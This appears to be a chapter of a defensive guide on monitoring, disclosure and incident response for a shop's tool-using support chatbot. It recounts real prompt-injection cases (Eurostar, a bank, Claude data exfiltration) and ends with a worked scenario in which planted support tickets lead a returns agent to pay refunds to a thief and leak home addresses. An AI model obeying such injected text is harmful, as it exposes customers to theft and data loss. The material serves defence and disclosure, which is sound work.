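A planned exercise doesn't show whether anyone would respond on an ordinary Sunday night. To test that, the shop can plant events at irregular times without warning the employees on duty. For example, a test account could read the decoy record or request several refunds to a test card. A manager who knows about the test can step in before anyone calls the police or locks a real account.

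The shop should mark these events in its records once they are over. At Uber, the alerts that were true but not malicious came mainly from the company's own security testers. Counting such alerts as real attacks would make precision look better than it is.

The shop should retest its monitoring after any change to the model, system prompt or tools. For detectors that read a model's internal activity, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) recommends checking the threshold after every update to that model. New tools can also cause false positives. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from one detector, as if every tool were new, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. A provider may change a model on its own, so the shop should also run a short test every month.

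New rules can first run in shadow mode, where the software records what it would have done but doesn't interfere. Pal and colleagues describe this as a standard step at Uber, followed by a limited release that the company can reverse. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes another agent in daily use, where a rule meant to catch fabricated text reacted to star ratings, which naturally repeat. The rule would have raised false alarms every day, but shadow mode exposed the mistake on the first day. After the developers fixed the rule and repeated their earlier tests, it ran for 26 days without a false alarm.

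### Four measures

The shop can follow its monitoring over time with four measures.

| Measure | Definition | How to count |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Time from the first unauthorised action until a person recognises it | Give the median and the longest time, and list undetected events separately |
| Share of test events caught | Staged attacks and planted events that a person recognised, divided by all of them | Report each tool and route separately |
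| Precision | Real attacks divided by all reviewed alerts | Leave out the shop's own tests |
| Customers wrongly blocked | Honest customers whom the monitoring stopped or delayed, divided by all honest customers who tried the same action | Count people, since one customer may try five times |

The time to detect should run until a person understands the alert, because nobody can act on an alert they haven't read. For the Instagram takeovers, the time to detect was 44 days.

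Wrongly blocked customers are easy to undercount because many leave without complaining. The shop should have someone examine a random sample of blocked calls. Pal and colleagues point out that the block rate alone is not an error rate. If it doubles in a week, the cause may be a bad rule or a wave of attacks.

A test with few events gives only a rough estimate of the share that employees catch. If they recognise 18 of 20 events, the measured share is 90%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. A fall to 16 in the next test could easily be chance. The shop should still find out why each event was missed, since the cause may be as simple as a wrong phone number.

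## Channels for customers, staff and researchers to report a suspected action

The victim knows whether they asked for the change, which even well-tested monitoring can't establish. In the shoe shop's log, a customer asking for a new email address can look exactly like a thief using that customer's session. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* quotes Microsoft's warning that such attacks may leave "little or no obvious trace". Meta apparently learned of the Instagram takeovers only when word of them spread on Telegram.

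Customers, staff and researchers learn of attacks in different ways. A support employee may hear the same odd complaint from four customers in a morning, and a security researcher may know how an attack works before it harms any customer. They need separate channels because a form that suits a researcher won't help a customer who has just lost their account.

### Telling customers what changed

Customers can't report a change they don't know about, so the shop should notify them whenever someone changes the email address, phone number, password or saved delivery address on their account, or has their personal data sent elsewhere.

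The notice has to go to the contact details on file before the change. In Zenity's attack on Salesforce's Einstein, the assistant replaced every contact's email address, so a notice sent to the current address would have gone to the attacker. The shop should keep sending notices to a replaced address for about 30 days. Otherwise a thief could change the email address on Monday and the password on Tuesday, and the owner would hear only about the first change.

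The application's code should write the notice from a fixed template that states what changed, when, and whether the chatbot made the change. The notice should leave out any text that customers or sellers typed. If it repeated the name on the account, for example, an attacker could put a phishing message in the name field and the shop would email it to the victim.

Each notice needs a "this wasn't me" link that works without a login, since the thief may have changed the password. The link should open a page with a button, and nothing should happen until the customer presses it, because some email security software opens links automatically. The button pauses further sensitive changes and sends an employee a report that includes the number of the tool call. It should not restore the old address or log anyone in, because that could let someone who had broken into the customer's old mailbox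 take over the account.

Thieves also send fake versions of these notices, so the shop should link to the same page from its home page and tell customers they can go there instead of clicking.

Most of these reports will be mistakes. Suppose the chatbot changes 3,000 email addresses a month and one of the changes is a theft. If 40% of victims respond to the notice, and 0.5% of honest customers press the button because they forgot the change or a partner made it, the shop gets about 15 false reports a month and an average of 0.4 true ones, so about 2.6% of reports are correct. But checking the false reports at five minutes each takes little more than an hour a month, and every report already identifies the tool call to check.

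### Reaching a person without the chatbot

The chat window should have a report button for customers who notice something wrong during a conversation, such as the request to confirm their identity that appeared in bunq's app. The button should be part of the ordinary application, because a hijacked model asked to file a report could reply that it had done so without filing anything. The button can automatically save the conversation number and recent tool calls, ask the customer what went wrong, and show a reference number.

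A report button doesn't help someone whose account was taken over by a stranger talking to the chatbot, because the victim never saw that conversation and may be unable to log in. The victim needs a phone number or web form that requires no login and reaches an employee. People who lost their Instagram accounts told 404 Media that they had no such route. A phone line answered by a voice agent with the same model and tools as the chatbot isn't a separate route, because an attack that worked on the chatbot may also work on the voice agent.

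Thieves will call this number as well, claim to be the victim and ask an employee to "restore" an email address. The shop should therefore separate reporting from recovery. Anyone can report an account and have sensitive changes paused, but anyone who wants access has to prove their identity in the usual way. The real owner may then lose some time to a malicious report, but won't lose the account because of it. The shop should let the customer go on buying shoes during a pause. An employee should review repeated reports about one account, because a resentful former partner could otherwise keep the pause in place for months.

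### Staff reports and flags from the model

Customers will often report an attack to support employees by saying something like "I never asked for that". The employees don't need to decide whether it was prompt injection. A button on the customer's record can open a short form with the trace already attached, so the employee only has to add what the customer said and what looks wrong. An employee with customers waiting will probably skip a form that takes ten minutes.

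Reports from the form should go to a named security contact who has a deputy and a phone number for nights and weekends, rather than to a shared mailbox, where everyone may assume a colleague has dealt with the message. The form should also accept reports without a conversation number, since a warehouse worker may notice a strange delivery note on a parcel label, or someone may see the shop's name in a Telegram channel.

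The operator can also give the chatbot's model a tool for flagging suspicious content. The flags would record attempts that the model resisted, which don't appear in the log of failed calls. The tool needs only two parameters, the identifier of the suspicious text and a category from a fixed list, and the application can attach its saved copy of the text. If the model could add an explanation in its own words, injected text could influence what the investigator reads.

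A flag from the model is evidence and should never authorise anything. An attacker could write a note that makes the model flag a rival seller's orders, or a note claiming that the security team has already cleared it. The software may become stricter after a flag, for example by holding consequential tool calls for the rest of the conversation. It should not suspend a seller, issue a refund or mark a text as safe because of a flag.

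A lack of flags is also weak evidence of safety. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist familiar attacks largely by recognising them. If so, models will mostly flag attacks they would have resisted anyway.

### Eurostar's lost report

Outside researchers often have only a company's published address for reporting flaws. In June 2025 Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, used one to report flaws in the train operator Eurostar's customer chatbot. The research began when an employee of the firm was planning a train trip from London, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*.

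*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes the four flaws that Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners found. The browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server with each new message, but the server checked only the latest one. Donald could therefore rewrite earlier messages, which reached the model unchecked, and end with a harmless one. Donald used this flaw to inject prompts that made the chatbot reveal its system prompt and the name of its model. The chatbot's replies could also carry code that ran in the browser, although Donald's test showed this only in the tester's own chat. The server also accepted almost any text as a conversation or message number. Donald thought an attacker might combine the last two flaws to run code in another customer's chat, but did not test the full attack.

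Donald emailed the report on 11 June and followed up on 18 June, but got no answer either time. Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, which summarises reporting by The Register, gives the later dates. On 7 July Ken Munro, the firm's managing partner, wrote to Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. About a week later Munro was told to use the disclosure programme, which the firm had already done. On 31 July the researchers learned that Eurostar had no record of their report. Eurostar had outsourced its disclosure process after the first email and opened a new page with a form. Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost this way.

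Pen Test Partners says the head of security suggested during the LinkedIn exchange that the firm's persistence could be seen as blackmail. Donald replied in the firm's published account that blackmail requires a threat and nobody had made one. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) adds that Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the original email.

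In City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar described the chatbot as an experimental service with no access to other systems, and said that no sensitive customer data had been at risk because a customer login protected it. It also said it encouraged responsible disclosure, reviewed all reports carefully and had promptly addressed the issues found in early testing. Eurostar didn't address the blackmail allegation in the quoted statements. Its claim of careful review is hard to reconcile with the seven weeks in which it couldn't find the report, though Donald concedes that the company may have been investigating the flaws by then.

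It is also unclear how much Eurostar fixed. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing its findings on 22 December, but quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had "fully fixed every issue".

The flaws may not have been very serious. The developer mldangelo, who works on a tool for attacking language-model applications, argues that most of the flaws weren't vulnerabilities. Donald had not read anyone else's data, caused an unauthorised action or run code in another person's browser. Knowing the system prompt gave an attacker nothing new, and some AI companies publish theirs.

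This is a fair reading of what Donald demonstrated. But the most worrying question was whether one customer could reach another's chat, and only Eurostar could answer it because testing this would have been outside the permitted scope. A company can justify a slow repair by rating the severity as low, but only after it has read the report.

The bank that Positive Security tested in 2026 also failed to answer the first email, and the two companies differed mainly in what happened to the second. Positive Security wrote to the bank's security address on 13 July, asking for a short acknowledgement, and wrote again two days later. The bank replied to the second email within nine minutes and announced a fix two and a half hours after that.

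### An address that researchers can find

A website can publish its security contact in a small file called security.txt. *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (Foudil and Shafranovich), which is RFC 9116 from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, defines the format and sets rules for sites that use it. The document is informational, and nobody has to publish the file. The table separates the document's rules from further steps that would suit the shoe shop.

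| Matter | RFC 9116 requires | RFC 9116 recommends | Further step for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | At least one email address, phone number or web page | Listing contacts in order of preference; encrypting emailed reports | A second contact for unanswered reports |
| Expiry | Exactly one expiry date | A date less than a year away | A test report every month |
| Location | The site's "/.well-known/" folder, over an encrypted connection | Monitoring the file for tampering | A copy on the chatbot's own subdomain |
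| Authenticity | Nothing | A digital signature | An alert when the file changes |
| Disclosure policy | Nothing | A link to the policy, with details of its scope | A policy that names the chatbot's tools |
| Replies | Nothing | Nothing | Published deadlines |

The copy on the subdomain matters because a file covers only the domain that serves it. If the chatbot runs on a separate help site, a researcher who looks there for a contact won't find the main site's file.

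Foudil and Shafranovich warn that no file may be better than an outdated one, because reports may go to the wrong people. Any outdated published address carries the same risk. When the shop changes its supplier for this work, it should search the old mailbox for open reports and keep forwarding new mail from it. A monthly test report would show within weeks if a mailbox had stopped working.

The file is meant for reports of flaws. The document advises against relying on it during an attack on the website, since an attacker who controls the site can replace the contact details with their own. Customers whose accounts have been stolen need the phone number, and a researcher who sees an attack in progress should confirm the contact details another way.

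### A policy that covers the chatbot's tools

ISO/IEC 29147 (*Information technology*, 2018) is the main international standard for disclosure policies. It sets out requirements and recommendations for vendors that choose to practise vulnerability disclosure, with guidance on receiving reports and publishing fixes, and sample policies in an annex. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work between receiving a report and publishing a fix. The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 29147 is still current, although ISO registered a project for a new one in October 2025. Because the 2018 edition predates chatbots with tools, the shop has to add some of its own rules.

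Most importantly, the policy has to state which tests researchers may run, because a security.txt file doesn't give them permission to test. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) advises operators to decide what to permit for each tool and for each route by which text reaches the model. The shop might allow researchers to attack its order lookup, refund and email-change tools through chat messages, uploaded files and the delivery notes of test orders. It should forbid them from planting text in real customers' orders, because they can't control who opens those orders.

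The shop should also give each researcher two test customer accounts and a test seller account. Donald could not determine at Eurostar whether one customer could reach another's data. With two customer accounts, a researcher can check this without touching a real person's data.

Researchers also want a safe harbour, which is a promise that the company won't take legal action against people who follow its rules. tianpan.co points operators to wording for good-faith AI research that HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, added in January 2026. The shop can make this promise only for itself, so it should also ask its model provider and payment company what testing they allow. OpenAI (2026) similarly tells researchers in its own programme to respect third parties' terms when they test connections to outside tools.

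*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes combining such legal protection with standard report forms, broad disclosure programmes and a shared system for passing reports to every company that a flaw affects. An attack on the shoe shop's chatbot may well work against other shops that use the same model, so the shop should ask on its form whether it may share the report with its suppliers.

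The policy should invite researchers to follow up after a stated number of days, tell them whom to contact next, and explain how the shop agrees on a publication date. Employees who answer reports need to know that announcing a plan to publish isn't blackmail, though demanding money in return for silence may be.

Some researchers doubt that private reporting makes sense for prompt injection. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that blocking one reported prompt creates an illusion of security, because someone will often find another the same day. This objection is strong when the company can only add to a list of blocked phrases, but much weaker when it can change the code around the model. The bank in Positive Security's case began converting the chatbot's output so that browsers would display code instead of running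 it, which works regardless of how the attack is worded. Keeping the report private for a short time gave the bank a chance to make this repair.

### Why programmes dismiss prompt injections

In October 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Anthropic that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's account. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger's own account. Anthropic's stated reason was that this was a model safety issue and not a security vulnerability, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. After Rehberger published the attack, Anthropic said such reports were in scope after all and attributed the mistake to a minor problem in its process.

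"Prompt injection" covers everything from a rude reply to a stolen account. tianpan.co describes reporting programmes that put all of these into one category and then fill up with screenshots of chatbots misbehaving. Reviewers learn to close such reports quickly, and can close a report about a dangerous tool call along with them.

Some companies exclude prompt injection from their bug bounties but accept reports of actions it causes. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections among the things Google's programme doesn't cover, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes a qualifying bug in which an injection makes Google Home unlock a door. The exclusion therefore seems to apply only to injections that change nothing beyond what the model writes. Researchers who read only the list of exclusions may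 not report an injection that qualifies.

Companies may also close a report because they already know about the weakness. Zenity hijacked Cursor's coding assistant through a support ticket, and *Pwn the Enterprise*, Zenity's summary of its 2025 attacks, quotes Cursor's reply calling the danger a known issue. Salesforce closed its case while its engineers were still working on a repair, and gave no date for it. To the researcher, a case closed this way looks much like a rejected one.

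The number of reports doesn't fully justify this impatience. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says the company received more than 140 reports in the first year of its AI rewards, and about one in six led to a product change. That was similar to the rate in its wider programme.

Reviewers who expect a flaw to work every time will also reject real injections. OpenAI requires that a reported injection succeed at least 50% of the time. This excludes one-off accidents, but 50% is too high for a shop. Suppose an injection that takes over an account works 8% of the time. An attacker who can try it 20 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.92^20, or about 81%. A seller who puts it into 1,000 orders can expect 80 stolen accounts.

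An employee who tries the same injection once will see it fail 92% of the time, and 20 attempts will all fail about 19% of the time. tianpan.co suggests that researchers report their success rate over at least 20 attempts. The shop should try the injection about as many times before concluding that it can't reproduce the attack, and more if the reported success rate is low.

### Severity by the action reached

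The shop can avoid much of this confusion by rating a report according to what the attacker can make happen. Microsoft does this in its severity classification for AI systems, where an injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without any interaction from them. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops one level to "important". Extracting a system prompt isn't a vulnerability in this scheme. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google gives its highest rating to attacks that change a victim's account or data.

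Neither scheme fits a support chatbot perfectly. Microsoft's levels concern harm to another user, but a customer who talks the shoe shop's chatbot into a refund they aren't owed harms the shop. "Interaction" also needs a careful definition, because the seller's attack requires the victim to ask where a parcel is. *Pwn the Enterprise* counts an attack as requiring a click only if the victim does something ill-advised. This is the better rule for a chatbot, which exists to answer such questions.

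| Severity | What the attacker can make happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Taking over another customer's account, obtaining other people's data or exceeding the refund limits, while victims use the chatbot normally | The seller's note changes an email address |
| High | The same harm, but only if the victim does something unusual | The customer has to approve a change they didn't ask for |
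| Medium | An unowed refund within the limits, or a harmful reply to another customer | The chatbot sends a customer to a phishing page |
| Low | A change only in the attacker's own conversation | The chatbot swears or reveals a system prompt that contains no secrets |

A bank would rate the phishing reply higher, because its customers have more to lose. Every operator should also check what the same text could make the chatbot do with its other tools, because a careful researcher stops testing once the flaw is clear.

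Before the shop gives a low rating to a report of a flaw that seems to affect only the reporter, it should find out who else can open the transcript. The bank at first thought Positive Security's finding affected only the reporter, but during the tests its system had automatically forwarded one of the researchers' conversations to a human agent. If the code had run on the agent's screen, the flaw would have been much worse, but Positive Security did not test this.

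If the shop pays rewards, they should follow the same scale, because the shop loses just as much when a known attack empties an account as when a new one does. tianpan.co recommends paying five to ten times as much for a new type of attack as for a known one, which makes sense for a model provider because it can use new attacks to train its models. A shop without money for rewards can still thank researchers by name on a web page, and security.txt has a field for linking to it.

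### What to ask for and how to answer

Microsoft asks researchers who report flaws in Copilot for clear, reproducible steps in writing or on video. tianpan.co also recommends including the model version, its settings and the tools available to it. An outsider usually can't see these details of a shop's chatbot, but the shop can find them in its log if the report gives the time and conversation number.

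| Field | Who supplies it | Why the shop needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, with the time zone | Reporter | To find the conversation |
| Account and conversation number | Software, where possible | To attach the trace |
| What the person asked for | Reporter | To compare with the tool call |
| What happened instead | Reporter | To identify the action and rate its severity |
| The attack text and where it was placed | Researcher, or the shop's saved copy | To repeat the attack and search for other copies |
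| Attempts and successes | Researcher | To estimate how often it works |
| Model, prompt and tool versions | The shop's log | To rerun the conversation |
| Other people's data seen | Reporter | To learn who else the attack affects |
| Planned publication, and who else knows | Researcher | To agree on dates |
| Contact details | Reporter, if they wish | To ask questions and send updates |

Customers should see only the questions about what they asked for and what happened. The description should be the only required field for everyone, since a customer may not know the conversation number.

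Everyone who gives contact details should get an automatic acknowledgement with a reference number, the date by which a person will reply and a contact to use if nobody does. A customer also needs to know whether the account is now paused and what to do next, such as changing the password on any other site where they use it. A researcher needs to know whether to stop testing. The automatic message shouldn't repeat the text of the report, because spammers could then enter someone else's address in the form and have the shop send that person advertisements.

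The shop could promise customers who report a theft a reply from a person within an hour, at least while its phone line is open. It could reasonably promise researchers a personal reply within two working days, a severity rating within ten and an update every two weeks. The shop sets these periods itself, and it should publish only deadlines it can meet all year. If Eurostar had promised automatic receipts, Donald would have known something was wrong with the mailbox when none arrived on 11 June.

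### False reports and floods

Foudil and Shafranovich expect a published contact to attract spam and the output of automatic scanners. Serious reports are also increasing. tianpan.co cites HackerOne figures from 2025 in which prompt injection findings rose by 540%.

Software can do much of the sorting by checking reports against the log. If a customer says that their email address changed, and the log shows that the chatbot changed it that morning, the report should go to the top of the queue. A report that matches no tool call can wait, but the shop shouldn't close it automatically, because the log may be incomplete. Publishing a list of things the shop doesn't pay for, such as rude replies and harmless system prompts, will also discourage some reports.

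The shop can limit how many reports one sender submits in an hour, but it should not limit how many it accepts about one subject, since a successful attack on hundreds of orders may produce hundreds of honest complaints at once. Grouping reports by seller, or by the new contact address on the affected accounts, lets one employee review them together. Three customers who report changes to the same new address give much stronger evidence than one, even though each might have been mistaken.

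False reports can also be deliberate. A seller might accuse a competitor of planting instructions, and could forge a screenshot as evidence. The shop should check the saved copy of the delivery note before it acts against anyone, and use a screenshot only to decide where to look.

### Reports that carry an attack or personal data

A good report about prompt injection contains the text of the attack, so an AI model that reads the report may follow the attack's instructions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes this danger for agents that read problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Like a model that searches the log, a model that sorts reports should have no consequential tools, and it should answer only with a category from a fixed list. It may move a report up the queue but should never close one, because an attacker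 could send a report that tells the model to dismiss the others.

Employees should read reports as plain text and open attachments on a machine without access to customer records. They shouldn't paste a suspicious passage into their own AI assistant to ask what it does. If a report becomes a ticket in another system, it should keep its "written by an outsider" label.

A customer's screenshot of the chat may also include a home address, part of a card number or a message from their doctor at the top of the phone's screen. The report form can avoid most of this by attaching the conversation automatically and telling customers they don't need to send a picture. If they send one anyway, the form can let them black out parts of the image before it uploads. Only the people who handle reports should be able to open the files, and the shop should set a date for deleting them.

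A researcher's evidence may contain someone else's data. The policy should tell researchers to stop as soon as they see a record that doesn't belong to them or to a test account. It should also tell them not to keep a copy, and to report only which record it was and what kind of data it held, since the shop can look up the record itself.

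## From a report or alert to containment

A report or alert shows only that something may have happened. The shoe shop should check the backend first, since the chatbot's reply may not match what it did. If the backend recorded a change that nobody entitled to it requested, the shop has an incident, even if the cause is still unknown.

The table lists the steps that follow, which overlap in practice. The product owner is the manager responsible for the chatbot.

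| Step | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the action | Customer support | Whether the backend record contradicts what the customer wanted |
| Rank its severity | Security employee on duty | How fast to respond, and whom to wake |
| Stop further harm | Security employee on duty for a tool; product owner for the whole chatbot | What to switch off |
| Preserve evidence | Security, with privacy staff | What to copy, and who may read it |
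| Find other victims | Security | What to search for, and how far back |
| Reverse the changes | Product owner, with legal staff if someone disputes a payment | Whom to repay, and which records to restore |
| Repair the cause | Product owner | What to change in the code |
| Retest and reopen | Product owner, if security agrees | When the tool may run again |

### Who may switch a tool off at night

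The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general guide to cyber incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3, 2025). The guide recommends that a company's policy state which roles may disconnect or shut down its technology, but it leaves the choice of roles to the company.

Guides written for AI incidents are more specific, but they disagree about who decides to take a model offline. In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry document, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, engineers carry it out and legal staff give advice. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) gives the decision to a "model governance lead". A small business such as a shoe shop is unlikely to have such a person, or a lawyer it can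 reach at night. OWASP suggests that small companies form a group of five to seven people who respond to incidents alongside their other jobs, and list a primary and a secondary contact.

The shop could let the security employee on duty switch off any tool immediately and explain the decision in the morning. If that person doesn't answer within ten minutes, the support shift leader may switch it off instead. Either of them may also take the whole chatbot offline if they can't reach the product owner. Switching a tool back on should require two people, since a thief may call and pretend to be a manager with angry customers. A mistaken shutdown does little harm if the tool handles only a few requests a night.

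### What the published guidance covers

NIST's guide applies to every kind of cyber incident and has no separate procedure for a hijacked chatbot, but NIST is considering changes. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) distinguishes incidents in which AI is the target from those in which someone uses it to deceive people.

OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI fill some of the gap, but much of OWASP's advice suits companies that train their own models. Its steps for removing the cause of an attack include retraining the model, checking its files and cleaning its training data, which a shop that rents a model can't do. The Coalition's advice is more useful because it matches containment to the type of system. It recommends resetting a chatbot's memory if it has one, quarantining a suspect source in a knowledge base, and disabling an agent's tools.

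The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has issued several relevant documents, but none is a step-by-step guide for this case. CISA (2025) announced a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA and other agencies, tells operators to develop and test response procedures but gives more space to prevention. The latest alert, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), is about attackers' own AI tools.

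*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is the closest match in subject. It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. But it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent does something significant that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to do. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because they count as instructed.

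That distinction helps people who study agents that misbehave without an attacker. In the first hour, the shop can't tell whether the agent followed injected instructions or made a mistake on its own, so it should switch off the tool in either case.

### How severe is it?

The shop has to rate an incident by what has already happened and what may still be happening, whereas the scale for researchers' reports measures what an attacker could do. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, suggests asking whether data has left the company, whether the assistant changed any records, whether the incident is continuing and whether the agent has broad permissions.

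| | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Wrong or rude text | Unowed refund to the customer's own card | Money or personal data sent to an outsider | Account taken over |
| Accounts affected | None | One | 2 to 50 | More than 50 |
| Reversibility | Nothing to reverse | The shop can reverse it alone | Reversal needs a bank or another company | Permanent, with serious harm to a customer |
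| Is it continuing? | No | No, but the flaw remains | Perhaps | Yes, through a consequential tool |

OWASP recommends scoring each factor separately and using the highest score as the overall severity, so that a stolen account isn't rated minor just because it affects only one customer. The shop has to word the criteria carefully, because if every permanent loss were critical, an unrecoverable €5 refund would alert the whole team.

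OWASP's example targets for critical incidents are to start containment within 15 minutes, remove the cause within four hours and restore service within eight. The 15-minute target is reasonable if one person can switch off a tool. The four-hour target is harder to defend, because a rushed team may settle for a repair that only looks complete.

### Containment by degrees

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that companies may suspend entire systems unnecessarily when they can't tell how far an AI incident has spread. A shop with good logs can often choose a narrower measure.

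| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one tool | New calls to that tool | Other tools, and harmful text in replies |
| Require human approval | Calls that a reviewer recognises as wrong | Calls that look normal, especially when reviewers are busy |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Everything the agent does with them, including through tools the shop forgot about | Replies to customers, and actions through other credentials |
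| Remove poisoned content from the knowledge base or memory | Further attacks from that copy | Other copies, new wording and the route itself |
| Take the chatbot offline | New conversations | Queued payments, scheduled jobs and accounts the thief already controls |

The agent uses credentials to log in to other systems. Revoking them is a good choice when the shop doesn't know which tool the attacker is using. But if the agent shares its credentials with the warehouse software, revoking them will stop deliveries too, so each agent should have its own.

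Taking the chatbot offline may be less safe than it seems, because it sends every customer with a question about a parcel to the same phone line that victims of the attack are trying to reach.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. These rules work faster than any employee, but only for patterns the monitoring recognises. An attacker could also trigger them to stop honest customers from getting refunds.

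Containment can destroy evidence, so the Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies first. This is essential before the shop clears a chatbot's memory or deletes a help page. Copying first is wrong when a tool is issuing refunds to a thief, because switching off the tool leaves the logs intact and the thief may receive more refunds while the shop makes copies.

The Coalition for Secure AI lists emergency prompt filters among its short-term measures. Blocking a phrase from the attack may help overnight, but it doesn't fix the vulnerability, because the attacker can reword the text and the tool will still accept the same call.

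### A stolen refund, hour by hour

Suppose the shop has a second agent that handles returns. When a parcel comes back, the agent reads the order record and any related support tickets, then issues a refund. Refunds normally go to the card used for the purchase. Forty days ago, the shop added a tool that sends them to a bank account instead, for customers whose card has expired.

Anyone can open a ticket by entering the order number printed on the parcel. A thief copies numbers from parcels at a collection point and opens tickets that tell the agent to pay the refunds into the thief's account. The ticket system drops the "written by an outsider" label, so the rule against payment destinations from untrusted text isn't triggered. The rule about shared contact details isn't triggered either, because it doesn't cover bank accounts.

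At 20:10 on a Tuesday, a customer called Dana fills in the shop's report form. The shop has emailed her saying it refunded €80 for her boots, but she hasn't received the money.

A support employee opens the report at 20:20 and sees in the payment record that the refund went to a bank account ending in 3307. Dana's card is still valid, and she has never given the shop a bank account. The employee doesn't know why the agent did this, but the record is enough to confirm an unauthorised action, so they call the security colleague on duty.

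By 20:26 the security employee has rated the incident high, because money went to an outsider and more may follow. At 20:32 they switch off bank refunds and try a test refund to check that the block works. Card refunds continue. The agent had been making six or seven bank refunds a day, so few honest customers will notice.

The payment company sends the shop's bank refunds in one batch at 06:00. At 20:40 the security employee asks it to hold the next batch, because switching off the tool would not stop that batch. The employee then saves the agent's full trace, the ticket, and the versions of the model, system prompt and tools, and asks the shop's suppliers to keep their records of these events.

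### Searching for the other victims

From 21:00 to 22:30, the security employee searches the log back to the day the tool was introduced, because starting from the date of Dana's refund would miss any earlier thefts.

| Search | Matches | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds to the account ending in 3307 | 6 refunds | 5 more thefts |
| Tickets with the same text hash as the one on Dana's order | 9 tickets | 2 that the agent ignored, and 1 about a parcel still on its way back |
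| Bank refunds whose account number first appeared in a ticket | 13 refunds | 5 thefts to a second account, and 2 honest refunds |
| Other tool calls in which the agent had read the thief's tickets | 2 emails | 2 customers' home addresses sent to the thief |

The hash search misses the tickets that name the second account because the thief worded them differently. The third search finds them because it looks for the flaw the thief exploited. It also returns tickets from two customers who had typed in their own account numbers, so someone has to read the matches before accusing anyone.

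Without the last search, the shop would have treated the incident only as a theft of money. The security employee calls the privacy officer at 22:40 because legal deadlines may already have started.

If the attack had come through a help page, it would have been faster to search for retrieved documents that keep appearing in conversations with safety violations, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest. A single poisoned page would stand out in that search, but here each order had its own ticket.

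The shop has found 11 thefts worth €870, but its search relied on the log's record of where each account number came from, and that record could be wrong. So on Wednesday morning, support employees compare the other 247 bank refunds with details that customers gave after logging in. They find no more thefts.

### Why the agent did it

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that older response plans assume that software behaves predictably, that a patch can fix its flaws and that evidence is in familiar places. Microsoft says that with ordinary software, responders can repeat the input, watch the failure and use the same input to prove that a patch works. But a language model may respond differently to the same prompt the next day.

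On Wednesday the investigators give a test copy of the agent the same order record, ticket and instructions. On the first try it refunds Dana's card correctly, but over 20 tries it pays the thief 12 times. When they remove the ticket's text and run another 20 tries, it never pays the thief. The difference is far too large to be chance, so the text very probably caused the theft.

Responders can't repeat the original event exactly, and the provider may have changed the model since. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore considers it essential to keep the model's raw output from the time of the incident.

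Someone also asks the agent why it paid the account ending in 3307. It answers that Dana had requested the change. This is weak evidence, because the agent's input includes the thief's ticket. The answer may point investigators to the ticket, but they still need to check who wrote it. The tests with and without the ticket are much better evidence.

Other companies hold the rest of the evidence. The ticket supplier may know which IP address the thief used, and the payment company can tell which transfers have gone out. The model provider may have a record of the requests. NIST says a supplier can sometimes detect an attack before its customers do, because it sees activity across many of them. Here, the payment company might know that other shops have sent refunds to the same account.

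NIST also recommends that contracts define each supplier's duties and its authority to act, such as whether it may deactivate a service immediately. If the shop waits until 20:40 on a Tuesday to look for the payment company's emergency number, it may miss the 06:00 batch. The shop also shouldn't expect the model provider to raise the alarm, because the Coalition for Secure AI assigns providers responsibility for the model's robustness but leaves businesses that use the model to detect incidents in their own applications.

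### Reversal, repair and retesting

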